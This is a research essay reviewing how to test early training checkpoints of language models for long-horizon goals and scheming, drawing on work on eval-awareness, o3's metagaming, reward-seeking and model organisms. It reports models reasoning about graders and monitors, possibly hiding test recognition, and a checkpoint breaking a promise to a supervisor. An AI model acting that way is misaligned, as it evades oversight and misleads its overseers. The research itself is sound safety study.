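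Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, tracked the reasoning a 32-billion-parameter model wrote in response to 444 harmful or suspicious requests. At the last pretraining checkpoint, the model raised the possibility of a test in about 1.2% of its reasoning. This low figure is hard to interpret because a model can't mention a test in reasoning it doesn't write out. The earliest checkpoints produced no reasoning in the required format, and the last pretraining checkpoint did so only 68% of the time. SFT then raised the rate, DPO cut it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by about half on average. Heidari and colleagues saw no such drop at DPO in the 32B model, but they used different prompts.

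Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on o3, a much more capable model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a stretch of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests that the model explicitly recognised as such rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stretch, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. The model also reasoned more about how its work would be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming, even in environments where the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a similar rise between early and late checkpoints of o3, and OpenAI has seen it in newer training runs.

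While working out how to maximise its reward, o3 wrote in one reasoning trace, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." Read literally, this describes a goal that ends with the episode. But it is a single remark, and o3 was thinking about what its graders wanted, which is the situation early testing is meant to avoid.

Later safety training makes it harder to interpret the absence of metagaming in a model's written reasoning. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the deployed model. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons or may have stopped writing such thoughts down, and is working on ways to tell the two apart.

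Another kind of self-knowledge appears at the same stage as the preferences Berg and Kaiser studied. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers insert the internal pattern for a concept such as "bread" and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. In these experiments, the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B could not tell real insertions from false alarms, and the DPO checkpoint was the first that could. The base model also gained some of this ability when the researchers applied DPO to it directly. The same kind of tuning can therefore make a model's choices more orderly and give it some access to its own state, though noticing an inserted concept is far from knowing how training works.

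### The dilemma for early testing

A useful checkpoint must come late enough in training for the model to have measurable preferences, but early enough that it has no reason to hide them. No such checkpoint exists if planning and stable preferences appear only with situational awareness or after it. Researchers could then attribute a null result to incompetence if the model was not yet aware, or to concealment if it was.

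The open models give a rough idea of the timing:

| Measure | Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall failures per 400 | OLMo-2-7B | 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| Effect of hidden valence on choice | OLMo-2-32B | Small | Larger | Near final size | Slightly smaller |
| Outputs with signs of test awareness | Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The rows describe different models, so they can't be combined into one training history. Still, the abilities that a horizon test needs and the first signs of test awareness seem to grow during the same few stages, so there may not be a long period when a model is capable enough to test but unaware that it is being tested.

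It only partly closes the gap, because a model can recognise a test without realising that choosing to wait could lead researchers to change the model. None of the OLMo studies measured when a model realises this, which could be long after it learns to compare two offers. The start of reinforcement learning in a capable model looks like the most promising point to test. At the beginning of the part of training that OpenAI examined, o3 mentioned alignment testing in only 2% of samples on tests designed to tempt it.

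Awareness also comes in degrees, which makes the dilemma less absolute. Suppose a checkpoint with a beyond-episode goal would wait for later coins in 80% of trials, but conceals the goal whenever it recognises the test. If it recognises the test 2% of the time, it will still wait in 78% of trials. At 20.6%, it will wait in about 64%, which is still far from a null result. But this argument relies on awareness that appears in the model's output. If a model recognises tests without mentioning them, the true rate could be far higher than 2%.

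No study appears to have measured goal horizons across the checkpoints of a single model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues, like others who measured time preferences directly, used finished models. Researchers could make a first attempt without much difficulty by running the deadline questions, a simple coin game and a test of situational awareness on each public OLMo checkpoint. This would show the order in which consistent choice and situational awareness appear in at least one model family, though Bharadwaj and Kirk warn that OLMo's training differs from that of frontier models.

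### Possible ways out

One way to separate planning from general knowledge is to use agents trained only in a narrow environment. Carlsmith suggests adapting the goal-misgeneralisation experiments of Langosco and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues. In the best-known example, an agent learned a game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. An agent like this can become very good at its game without any concept of developers or retraining. Researchers could train it until it reliably waits for larger rewards within an episode, then test whether it also waits for rewards that come after the episode ends.

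However, the result may not apply to language models. A game agent starts with no concept of time, while a language model is trained on a great deal of text by people who save, plan and care about what happens after they die, so it might extend its goals in ways the agent never would. A simple agent may also be unable to represent another episode, in which case its refusal of later coins could be as hard to interpret as a base model's. Narrow agents are best suited to general questions, such as whether longer training episodes produce longer horizons, and can't establish the horizon of a particular language model.

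Another option is to limit what a language model learns about its own training. SFT data may be the easiest place to start. Bharadwaj and Kirk examined 6,735 safety prompts in OLMo 3's training data, along with the example answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written for OLMo 3 to imitate. They found that 21% of the answers raised the possibility that the prompt was a test. Developers could easily remove such answers, and could also filter pretraining text about AI training and evaluation. Christian and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering pretraining data made models more resistant to attack, although neither study was designed to keep a model unaware of its training.

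Filtering might teach a model not to mention tests without stopping it from recognising them, which would leave researchers worse off because they would lose a warning sign. Reinforcement learning may also undo the filtering. o3 became more aware of alignment tests without training on any, and OpenAI thinks reasoning about how a task is graded may be broadly useful for earning reward. If so, filtering could delay awareness, but a long enough training run would probably produce it anyway. The delay might be enough for an early test, which only needs the model to stay unaware of tests until researchers have measured its horizon and, if necessary, corrected it.

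The remaining option is to do goal-shaping training earlier, as Carlsmith proposed, which would also make the model competent sooner. The checkpoint studies suggest this is feasible. She and colleagues made half-trained checkpoints usable with a small amount of dialogue training, and Huang and Cai saw behaviour change within 2,000 steps after instructions entered the data. If DPO is what makes choices follow preferences, developers could try it on a model trained on much less text about AI.

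But results from a tuned copy of an early checkpoint may not apply to the main training run. A stable preference for coins within the episode might come from the tuning, and the main run could produce something else. Huang and Cai's sibling models shared a base but gave way on different questions, which shows how far such branches can diverge. Early tuning would be more informative as a permanent part of the main run, because any goals it produced would at least belong to the model that developers intend to release. Having fewer stages between the test and the release also helps. Huang and Cai found that when developers skipped SFT and trained OLMo-3 7B by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, the base predicted between 33% and 94% of what its unpressured answers had left unexplained in the final pattern, whereas it had predicted very little with SFT in between.

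## Telling a missing goal from a missing ability

Suppose researchers test a checkpoint from early reinforcement learning, and it never waits for coins in the next episode. They might conclude that the checkpoint isn't scheming now and that this kind of training doesn't instil goals that extend beyond the episode. If the checkpoint can't plan, the result supports only the first conclusion.

A checkpoint that can't plan can't be scheming, so showing inability is enough to rule scheming out. Balesni and colleagues note that developers have relied mainly on inability in their safety cases so far. To make this argument, developers break a dangerous ability into parts, test the model on tasks for each part, and combine the results into a probability that the model has the whole ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* credits DeepMind with a clear claim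 of this kind, which avoids the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned. But developers are working to add many of the missing abilities, so the external reviewers want such a safety case to specify how long it remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

A checkpoint may already have a goal that it can't yet act on, so its inability to pursue a goal doesn't show what goals the training instils. Training does little to change such a goal as long as the goal doesn't affect reward.

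### How much a null result changes

Bayes' rule shows how far a null result should move the researchers. Let p be their probability, before the test, that the checkpoint has a beyond-episode goal. Let d be the chance that the test detects such a goal if it exists (its detection power), and f the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After a null result, the probability of a goal is

P(goal | null) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

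Suppose p is 20% and f is 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on d.

| Detection power | Probability of a goal after a null result | Probability of a goal after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

The bottom row describes a checkpoint that can't plan at all. It is as likely to trigger the test without a beyond-episode goal as with one, so neither result changes the 20% chance that it has one. The researchers could still be confident that it isn't scheming. If they are 95% sure that it can't make the necessary plans, the chance that it is scheming is at most 5%.

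Uncertainty about whether a checkpoint can plan also lowers a test's power to detect goals. If there is a 50% chance that the checkpoint can plan, and the test detects 90% of goals in models that can plan but only 5% in models that can't, its overall power is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5% = 47.5%. A null result then lowers the probability of a goal from 20% to about 12%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests in general. If a procedure provokes harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and also in 90% of safe ones, a clean result provides no evidence about whether a model is safe. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result provides about 3.2 bits if the test detects 90% of unsafe models, but only 0.08 bits if it detects 10%. It would take about 42 clean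 results from the weaker test to match one from the stronger.

Those 42 results would have to be independent, and for an early checkpoint they probably wouldn't be. A checkpoint that can't work out that pulling a lever opens a vault 45 steps later will fail for the same reason in every version of the game. Kaur raises a similar problem with models that recognise tests. If a single strategy determines all of a model's answers, collecting more answers reveals nothing beyond that strategy.

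A positive result can be useful even when a null result isn't. With 10% detection power, a null result barely changes the odds that a goal exists, but a positive one doubles them. Kaur finds the same asymmetry in safety benchmarks. In an example with 520 prompts, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean record if the harm rate is below about 0.13%, and weaker evidence if the rate is higher.

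### Predicting what full effort would achieve

To estimate detection power, researchers need to know what a checkpoint could do if it tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a way to work this out for goals that a model receives in its prompt. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

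GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full effort − random performance)

where "full effort" means the best result that a model with the same capabilities could expect. A score of 1 means that the model uses everything it has, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. A model that could reach 17 cm but builds 16 cm towers scores 0.5. A weaker model that also builds 16 cm towers, but can't build taller ones, scores 1.

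Everitt and colleagues used a model's performance on subtasks to estimate how well it would do with full effort. In the tower task, a model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. The researchers first asked the model just to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding errors of this size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the larger task as it did in the subtask.

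In three other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first they only had to describe the towers, in the second they had to build them despite random disruptions, and in the third they also had to measure the blocks. Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full effort on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, but it went ahead without doing so and built a poor pair of towers.

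The score was distinct from ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building the towers they were told to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build, which lowered their scores. Everitt and colleagues also took the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, to check whether longer prompts could explain the shortfall. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so prompt length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of full effort.

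Researchers could make the same kind of prediction for a horizon test. Suppose a checkpoint identifies the larger reward 95% of the time, the later one 90% of the time, and the consequence of pulling the lever 60% of the time. If these errors are independent and any one of them leads the checkpoint to take the nearer coins, a checkpoint that wanted coins over all time would wait in about 51% of trials. If it waits in only 5%, the errors can't explain the shortfall. But if it understood the lever only 5% of the time, it would wait in about 4% of trials even with the long-term goal, so taking the nearer coins would reveal little about its goal. Researchers can check the prediction using choices between rewards within the episode, which require the same skills.

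The method has limits that matter more for early checkpoints than for finished models. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model can see how the subtasks fit together, because otherwise poor planning would look like a lack of goal-directedness. Their models usually could, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The researchers also excluded runs that a model couldn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, which for an early checkpoint might be most of them. If a checkpoint's abilities are no better than chance, the denominator in the formula is zero and the score is undefined. That is better than a score of 0, which researchers could mistake for a missing goal.

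Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and blame inability for a null result that comes from a lack of motivation, because a checkpoint that makes no effort on the subtasks will appear less able than it is. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks take less motivation than long tasks, which is plausible for a finished model but untested for a partly trained one.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. It extends item response theory, a statistical model that relates a test taker's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a right answer. In its experiments, differences in propensities such as risk aversion predicted how systems with similar capabilities would perform. Comparing a checkpoint with other models of similar ability might likewise show whether its refusals are unusual.

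### Measuring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

Everitt and colleagues have to know which abilities a task requires. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid this by asking how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single choice among n actions, it is

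MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

where E is the average over what the system actually does, and π_β is the behaviour that the goal predicts. The probability of each action under π_β is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system chooses the best action more reliably. For any given level of success, π_β is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so the observer assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and how well it does.

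The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its choices has an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

MEG is always zero for a goal that the system can't affect. If a mouse can't influence whether the cheese arrives, both of its actions have the same expected utility. Assuming that the mouse wants the cheese then predicts random behaviour for every β, which is no better than guessing. Similarly, if a coin game erases everything between episodes, a checkpoint that cares deeply about the next episode's coins scores zero for that goal, however capable it is. A low score can be evidence that the checkpoint lacks the goal only if the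 game gives it a real way to affect the next episode.

A checkpoint that has a goal may still score low on goal-directedness if it can't pursue the goal reliably. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a small grid with a goal square and a cliff. An agent that followed the best route except for random moves 10% of the time scored 2.4 for goal-directedness toward the grid's reward. With random moves half the time, the score fell to 0.2. Both agents were following the same route to the same goal, but the second agent's behavior gave less evidence of it. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of such evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

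A horizon test would also need a small change to the measure, because MEG scores systematically avoiding a goal as highly as pursuing it. A checkpoint that always takes 10 coins now over 30 in the next episode would get the highest possible score for pursuing coins in the next episode, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance. A checkpoint that always chose the first option would correctly score zero if the researchers varied the order of the options.

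They also prove a result that could make long horizons easier to study. If all of a system's influence on a distant outcome passes through some nearer state, its MEG for that state is at least as high as its MEG for the outcome. For example, an agent with a goal about next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". Suppose the only way to pass coins to the next episode is to leave them in a vault at step 100. Researchers could then test for goal-directedness towards the vault without running the next episode. If they found some, the checkpoint's goal might still be only to fill the vault, and if they found none, the checkpoint might not have learned that the vault passes coins to the next episode.

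### Planting a goal and looking for it

Estimates from subtasks or scores depend on a theory of what the test requires. A more direct method is a positive control, in which researchers give a copy of the checkpoint a long-term goal, by instruction or further training, and see whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, a null result on the original checkpoint is very weak evidence that the checkpoint lacks such a goal. Carlsmith recommends a broader version of this approach, known as "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately induce parts of scheming to study them.

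The control should include a copy with a goal that ends with the episode. For example, researchers could tell one copy to collect as many coins as possible over all episodes, tell another to collect as many as possible in the current episode only, and give the original neither instruction. They could then compare how often the three versions wait for coins in the next episode.

| Told to value all episodes | Told to value this episode only | No instruction | Interpretation |
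|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 5% | The test works, so the null result is informative |
| 7% | 5% | 5% | The test misses even an instructed goal |
| 85% | 83% | 84% | The checkpoint probably ignores when coins arrive |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* shows how this works for a different kind of motive. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to know whether a model tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. They trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then trained each copy on invented documents in which two of these parties wanted opposite coding styles, and checked whose style it adopted. They repeated this with the preferences swapped.

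On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party for all three copies. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader over the user in the copy trained to please users. The researchers attribute this mostly to the copy rather than the test, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and separate checks had shown that the user-pleasing trait was the least firmly learned. Without those checks, they couldn't have told whether the test was weak or the goal was weakly learned. *Did you lie?* (2026), which evaluates lie detectors on deliberately deceptive models, likewise leaves out one model that didn't lie consistently enough.

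Researchers can also plant goals of different strengths to find the weakest preference that their test detects. In the coin game, they might train copies to give up 2, 5 or 10 coins for 30 in the next episode. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a similar check on a measurement of how sharply a model's error rises as its internal activity changes. The researchers planted one direction with an expected value of 2 and another with an expected value of 4, and measured 2.00 and 4.00. Their later readings of 2 were therefore unlikely to result from the method being unable to register higher values.

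Passing the control doesn't guarantee that the test would detect a goal the checkpoint acquired in training. In the control, an instruction states the goal in every trial, so the model only has to understand it and comply. A goal from training has to influence the choice without a reminder, and the model has to recognise that the offer is relevant to it. If a checkpoint makes that connection only when instructed, the control overstates the test's power to detect trained goals. The control may understate that power for a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, which can fail by not following instructions even if its training text has already given it a leaning that affects its choices.

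Training a goal into the checkpoint avoids the reminder but adds other problems. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted behaviour should show it reliably and remain about as capable as the original. For an early checkpoint, a gain in capability may be the greater risk. Thousands of examples of waiting for later coins could teach the checkpoint the planning skill it lacked, and the test would then detect the goal only because the training had taught that skill. Researchers should repeat the ability tests after planting the goal. They should also train the goal in settings unlike the coin game, so that the trained copy can't pass by repeating a memorised choice.

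A planted goal may also be easier to find than a natural one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity. Success varied greatly with the training method, and quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's normal training.

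Other models learned a quirk only by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words identified the quirk in 16% of attempts on these models, compared with 41% on models the researchers had trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find, but they didn't test this.

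These results concern tools that inspect a model's internals, so they may not apply to tests of its choices. Still, they are a reason to treat the detection rate for planted goals as optimistic. If a test finds 90% of planted goals but is two and a half times less likely to find natural ones, it finds only 36% of natural goals. With the earlier prior of 20%, a null result would then leave the probability of a goal at about 14% instead of 2.6%.

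### Looking for hidden ability in activations

When a checkpoint fails both the test and the control, researchers can look inside it for abilities that its behaviour doesn't show. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The model was given a whole grid with walls as text and had to reach a goal square, moving one square at a time. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and had more walls. From behaviour alone, this could mean that it was less able or that it was trying less.

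To distinguish the two, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. The reconstructed map was imprecise, especially for walls, but it placed the model and its goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid were the best moves on this map. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate picture of where things were.

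That figure probably overstates how many errors the map explains. Two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so a wrong move will sometimes be right on a blurry map by chance. The model's moves also matched the best route more often on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded one (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that reducing the blurry map to one exact position for the model and one for its goal discards some of what the model represents.

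They also used a second network to decode the model's plans from its activity. The network predicted the model's next move 66% of the time (chance was 25%) from activity just after the model had finished reasoning. It predicted the next five moves exactly 7.3% of the time (chance was about 0.1%) from activity before the reasoning. So the model seems to represent more than its next move, although only roughly.

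Researchers could try to decode from an early checkpoint when each reward arrives and what the lever does. If they can decode both and the checkpoint still takes the nearer coins, ignorance is a less likely explanation. But the checkpoint may represent these facts without using them, as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 seemed to do with deadlines. Arghal and colleagues tried to test whether the model used what it represented by replacing parts of its activity. Its moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activity in single layers, at the points where they had decoded the maps, had no effect, so they haven't shown that the maps guide the moves.

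A failure to decode would be even harder to interpret. A simple linear decoder recovered only 39% of squares on grids where the more flexible network recovered nearly 76%, so whether an ability appears to be missing can depend on the decoder. The study shows how to look for knowledge and plans, which could help explain a null result. It doesn't show how to find a goal that the model has without being told, because the model received its goal in the prompt.

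### Whether later capability amplifies early tendencies

Someone who favours early testing could reply that a checkpoint doesn't need to plan well. Even a weak model might show a slight tendency to wait for later coins, which training would amplify as the model became more capable. Researchers would only need enough trials to detect this tendency.

The best evidence for this comes from the grader experiments. After validating their test, the Apollo Research and OpenAI team ran it on four checkpoints from the capabilities training of o3. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% of the time if they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from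 16 percentage points to 78.

The team concluded that the rise wasn't adequately explained by later checkpoints having learned the documents better or having more room to recall them in longer reasoning. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences grew, while the differences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't become more responsive to everyone. On two of the four main sets, however, the evidence that the grader's influence grew was mixed.

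This shows that an early difference can grow, but it supports early testing less than it seems to. Both o3 checkpoints came from reinforcement learning on an already capable model, which could understand the documents and carry out the task. A checkpoint from partway through pretraining might show no difference at all. The growth may also have come from training that rewarded attention to graders, in which case the early difference was an early effect of that training rather than a disposition that emerged more fully as the model became more capable. Researchers who saw several small differences at the early checkpoint also would not have known which one would grow. For other dispositions, Huang and Cai found that pretraining checkpoints barely predicted which questions the released model would give way on, although Christian and colleagues found broad value biases that lasted.

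Greater capability could also remove a long-term goal. Before a model can plan, a goal of getting coins in the next episode doesn't reduce the number it collects in the current one. Once the model can plan, it may openly give up coins in the current episode to get coins in the next, and if it isn't yet situationally aware, training will push against the goal. A weak tendency at an early checkpoint might therefore grow, disappear or stay the same.

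More trials help only if a long-term goal affects the checkpoint's behaviour. If a checkpoint waits 10% of the time with a long-term goal and 5% without one, about 430 trials in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it can't connect its choice with the later coins, the expected difference is zero however many trials are run.

Researchers could distinguish a growing tendency from a growing ability by running the positive control at every checkpoint. Suppose an early checkpoint waits 15% of the time when told to value all episodes, 5% when told to value only this one, and 10% with no instruction. The uninstructed rate is halfway between the other two. If the rates at a later checkpoint are 85%, 5% and 45%, the uninstructed rate is still halfway. The model now waits far more often without instruction, most likely because it has become better at acting on a preference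 it already had. If the uninstructed rate had stayed at 10%, the preference would have almost disappeared even though the rate had not changed.

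## What follows if goals are only patterns in behaviour

Saying that a checkpoint has become better at acting on "a preference it already had" assumes that a preference can exist before the model acts on it. Some critics of the case for scheming doubt this because they think that describing a model's goal only summarises its behaviour. On their view, a checkpoint whose choices form no pattern has no goal for researchers to miss. If they are right, the objection to early testing may be much weaker, but so may the reason for testing early.

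### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024) set out the dispute in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they criticise an argument for expecting schemers. According to that argument, a huge variety of beyond-episode goals would lead a model to do well in training for strategic reasons, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. Since there are more ways to be a schemer, the argument goes, training will probably produce one.

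Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every way of fitting those 992 answers gets the rest wrong, yet networks trained like this do generalise. Counting possibilities gives a probability only if they are all equally likely, and training evidently makes some more likely than others.

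The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests treating possibilities as equally likely only when they concern whatever explains everything else. The counting argument might therefore survive if a model's goal came first and its behaviour followed from it. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. It pictures a "goal slot" inside the model, with separate machinery that pursues whatever the slot contains. The opposing view is goal reductionism, in which, as they put it, "the behaviors come first, and goal-attribution happens later." On this view, a model learns many heuristics that are active in different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to sum them up as a goal.

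If a checkpoint collects coins and pulls levers, a realist would say that something inside it represents "coins in this episode" or "coins over all time", and that this explains why it pulls the levers. A reductionist would say that "it wants coins" is shorthand for the fact that it picks up coins when they are near and pulls levers when they are in view.

### Goal slots, a hospital and a frog

Belrose and Pope argue that training puts little pressure on a network to develop a goal slot. Machinery that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for the current one, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for the current task. A network that only collects coins in 100-step games gains nothing from being equally able to pursue gems, or coins a year away.

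This is less persuasive for a language model that learns from thousands of different tasks. Such a model has to take a goal from the prompt and work towards it, so something like a slot could be worth having. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that evolution shapes whole organisms, yet organisms have many specialised parts. But a slot that users fill doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own when they leave it empty, which is what a horizon test on an uninstructed checkpoint is meant to detect.

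Even a model with an explicit inner objective may not act as that objective suggests. Belrose and Pope imagine a program that plans hospital operations. It uses a language model to generate N possible plans and a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its choice also depends on which plans the language model tends to generate. With a very large N, it would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope doubt that it would blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because they see no reason why a classifier trained on past plans would give blackmail an especially good score.

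The example is relevant to horizons because a lawsuit may come years after the operation. The program's objective concerns a distant event, but the program doesn't try to influence what happens in between. Likewise, researchers who found an internal score for next-episode coins couldn't conclude from this alone that the checkpoint would give up anything to get them. It is less clear how far this point extends. The classifier reacts to features of a written plan and has no model of the plan's consequences. A system that scored plans by simulating their consequences might well find that blackmail serves its objective.

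The frog example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If most small black dots around a frog are flies, a frog that aims at black dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor assumed that there must be a fact about which aim the frog has, and attacked the theory of natural selection for failing to settle it. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reject that assumption. They think that no frog has a goal that precise, and that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

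The gold coins raise the same puzzle. If training never offers a trade between coins now and coins after the episode, a checkpoint may not have either goal. But a researcher can throw the frog a black pellet, or offer the checkpoint coins at step 105, and see what it does. Belrose and Pope accept that such cases count, arguing in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change without a change in its behaviour in some possible scenario. Their reductionism therefore covers what a model would do as well as what it has done. Training is unlikely to have included the scenarios that matter most for scheming, such as a real opportunity to take power.

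### When attributing a goal is justified

Belrose and Pope count Daniel Dennett among the philosophers who favour some form of reductionism, though he is less dismissive of goals than they are. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes systems that people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and *True Believers* (1981) defends the idea at length. An observer who takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted this way, reliably and in many cases, really has beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

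Attributing a goal is justified when it lets the observer make predictions they couldn't make before. This requirement excludes objects such as the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. One could describe the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, but this adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to fit.

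Some null results would fail this standard. For a checkpoint that always takes whichever offer comes first, "it picks the first option" predicts more of its behaviour than "it cares only about this episode". Researchers should then report that they found no goal, which is different from finding a goal with a short horizon. Finding a stable short-term goal would at least identify something that might last into later training.

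Dennett denies that his account makes goals subjective. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They could predict how a stockbroker's fingers would move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would miss a real pattern. Observers can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact.

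Dennett also accepts that the stance can fail, as when people hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves and it gives no stable answer about what they want. He thinks there is then no fact about exactly what they want, although it is a fact that the method has broken down. A stronger realist would insist that they still have some definite desire. On Dennett's view, if swapping two labels reverses a checkpoint's choices, the checkpoint may have no goal horizon at all, rather than one that is hidden or hard to measure.

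A system can behave in an orderly way and still have a vague goal. A thermostat's goal seems to be a warmer room, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to different equipment. Dennett thinks a system's goals become more specific as it gains more ways of sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A simple game agent that ignores coins after step 100 might be tracking steps, screens or remaining energy, and its behaviour will fit all three descriptions equally well until researchers vary these quantities separately.

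Dennett treats it as a separate question whether a matching pattern inside the head produces the pattern in behaviour. He expected some version of that idea to prove correct but didn't think it was inevitable. The answer matters in practice for AI safety. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, which explains Dennett's account to people working on AI safety, agrees that being an agent means being predictable in this way, but adds that understanding the mechanism seems the best way to predict how a system will respond to new kinds of input. A pattern that holds in every early test may stop holding when the model learns to plan, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't show this in advance.

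Language models are also harder to interpret than animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer infer the third. Observers can usually guess an animal's drives, such as hunger or fear, and so work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, they are often unsure of both its desires and its beliefs. An instructed control therefore helps researchers interpret a refusal to wait, because it supplies the desire and leaves only the belief to infer.

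### Replies to the essay

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that people often act on goals they represent explicitly. For example, he buys a flight because he wants to go to New York, and he has in mind both the destination and how the purchase gets him there. Reductionism risks leaving this out. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a thin sense. But if models pursue explicit goals as strategically as people do, he thinks they meet a much more demanding standard for having goals.

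A reply to critics said the essay wasn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. It attacked goal realism to close off one way of rescuing the counting argument. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because both sides can accept that a future model might pursue an objective across many situations. They still disagree about whether it could do so without something inside it that functions as the goal.

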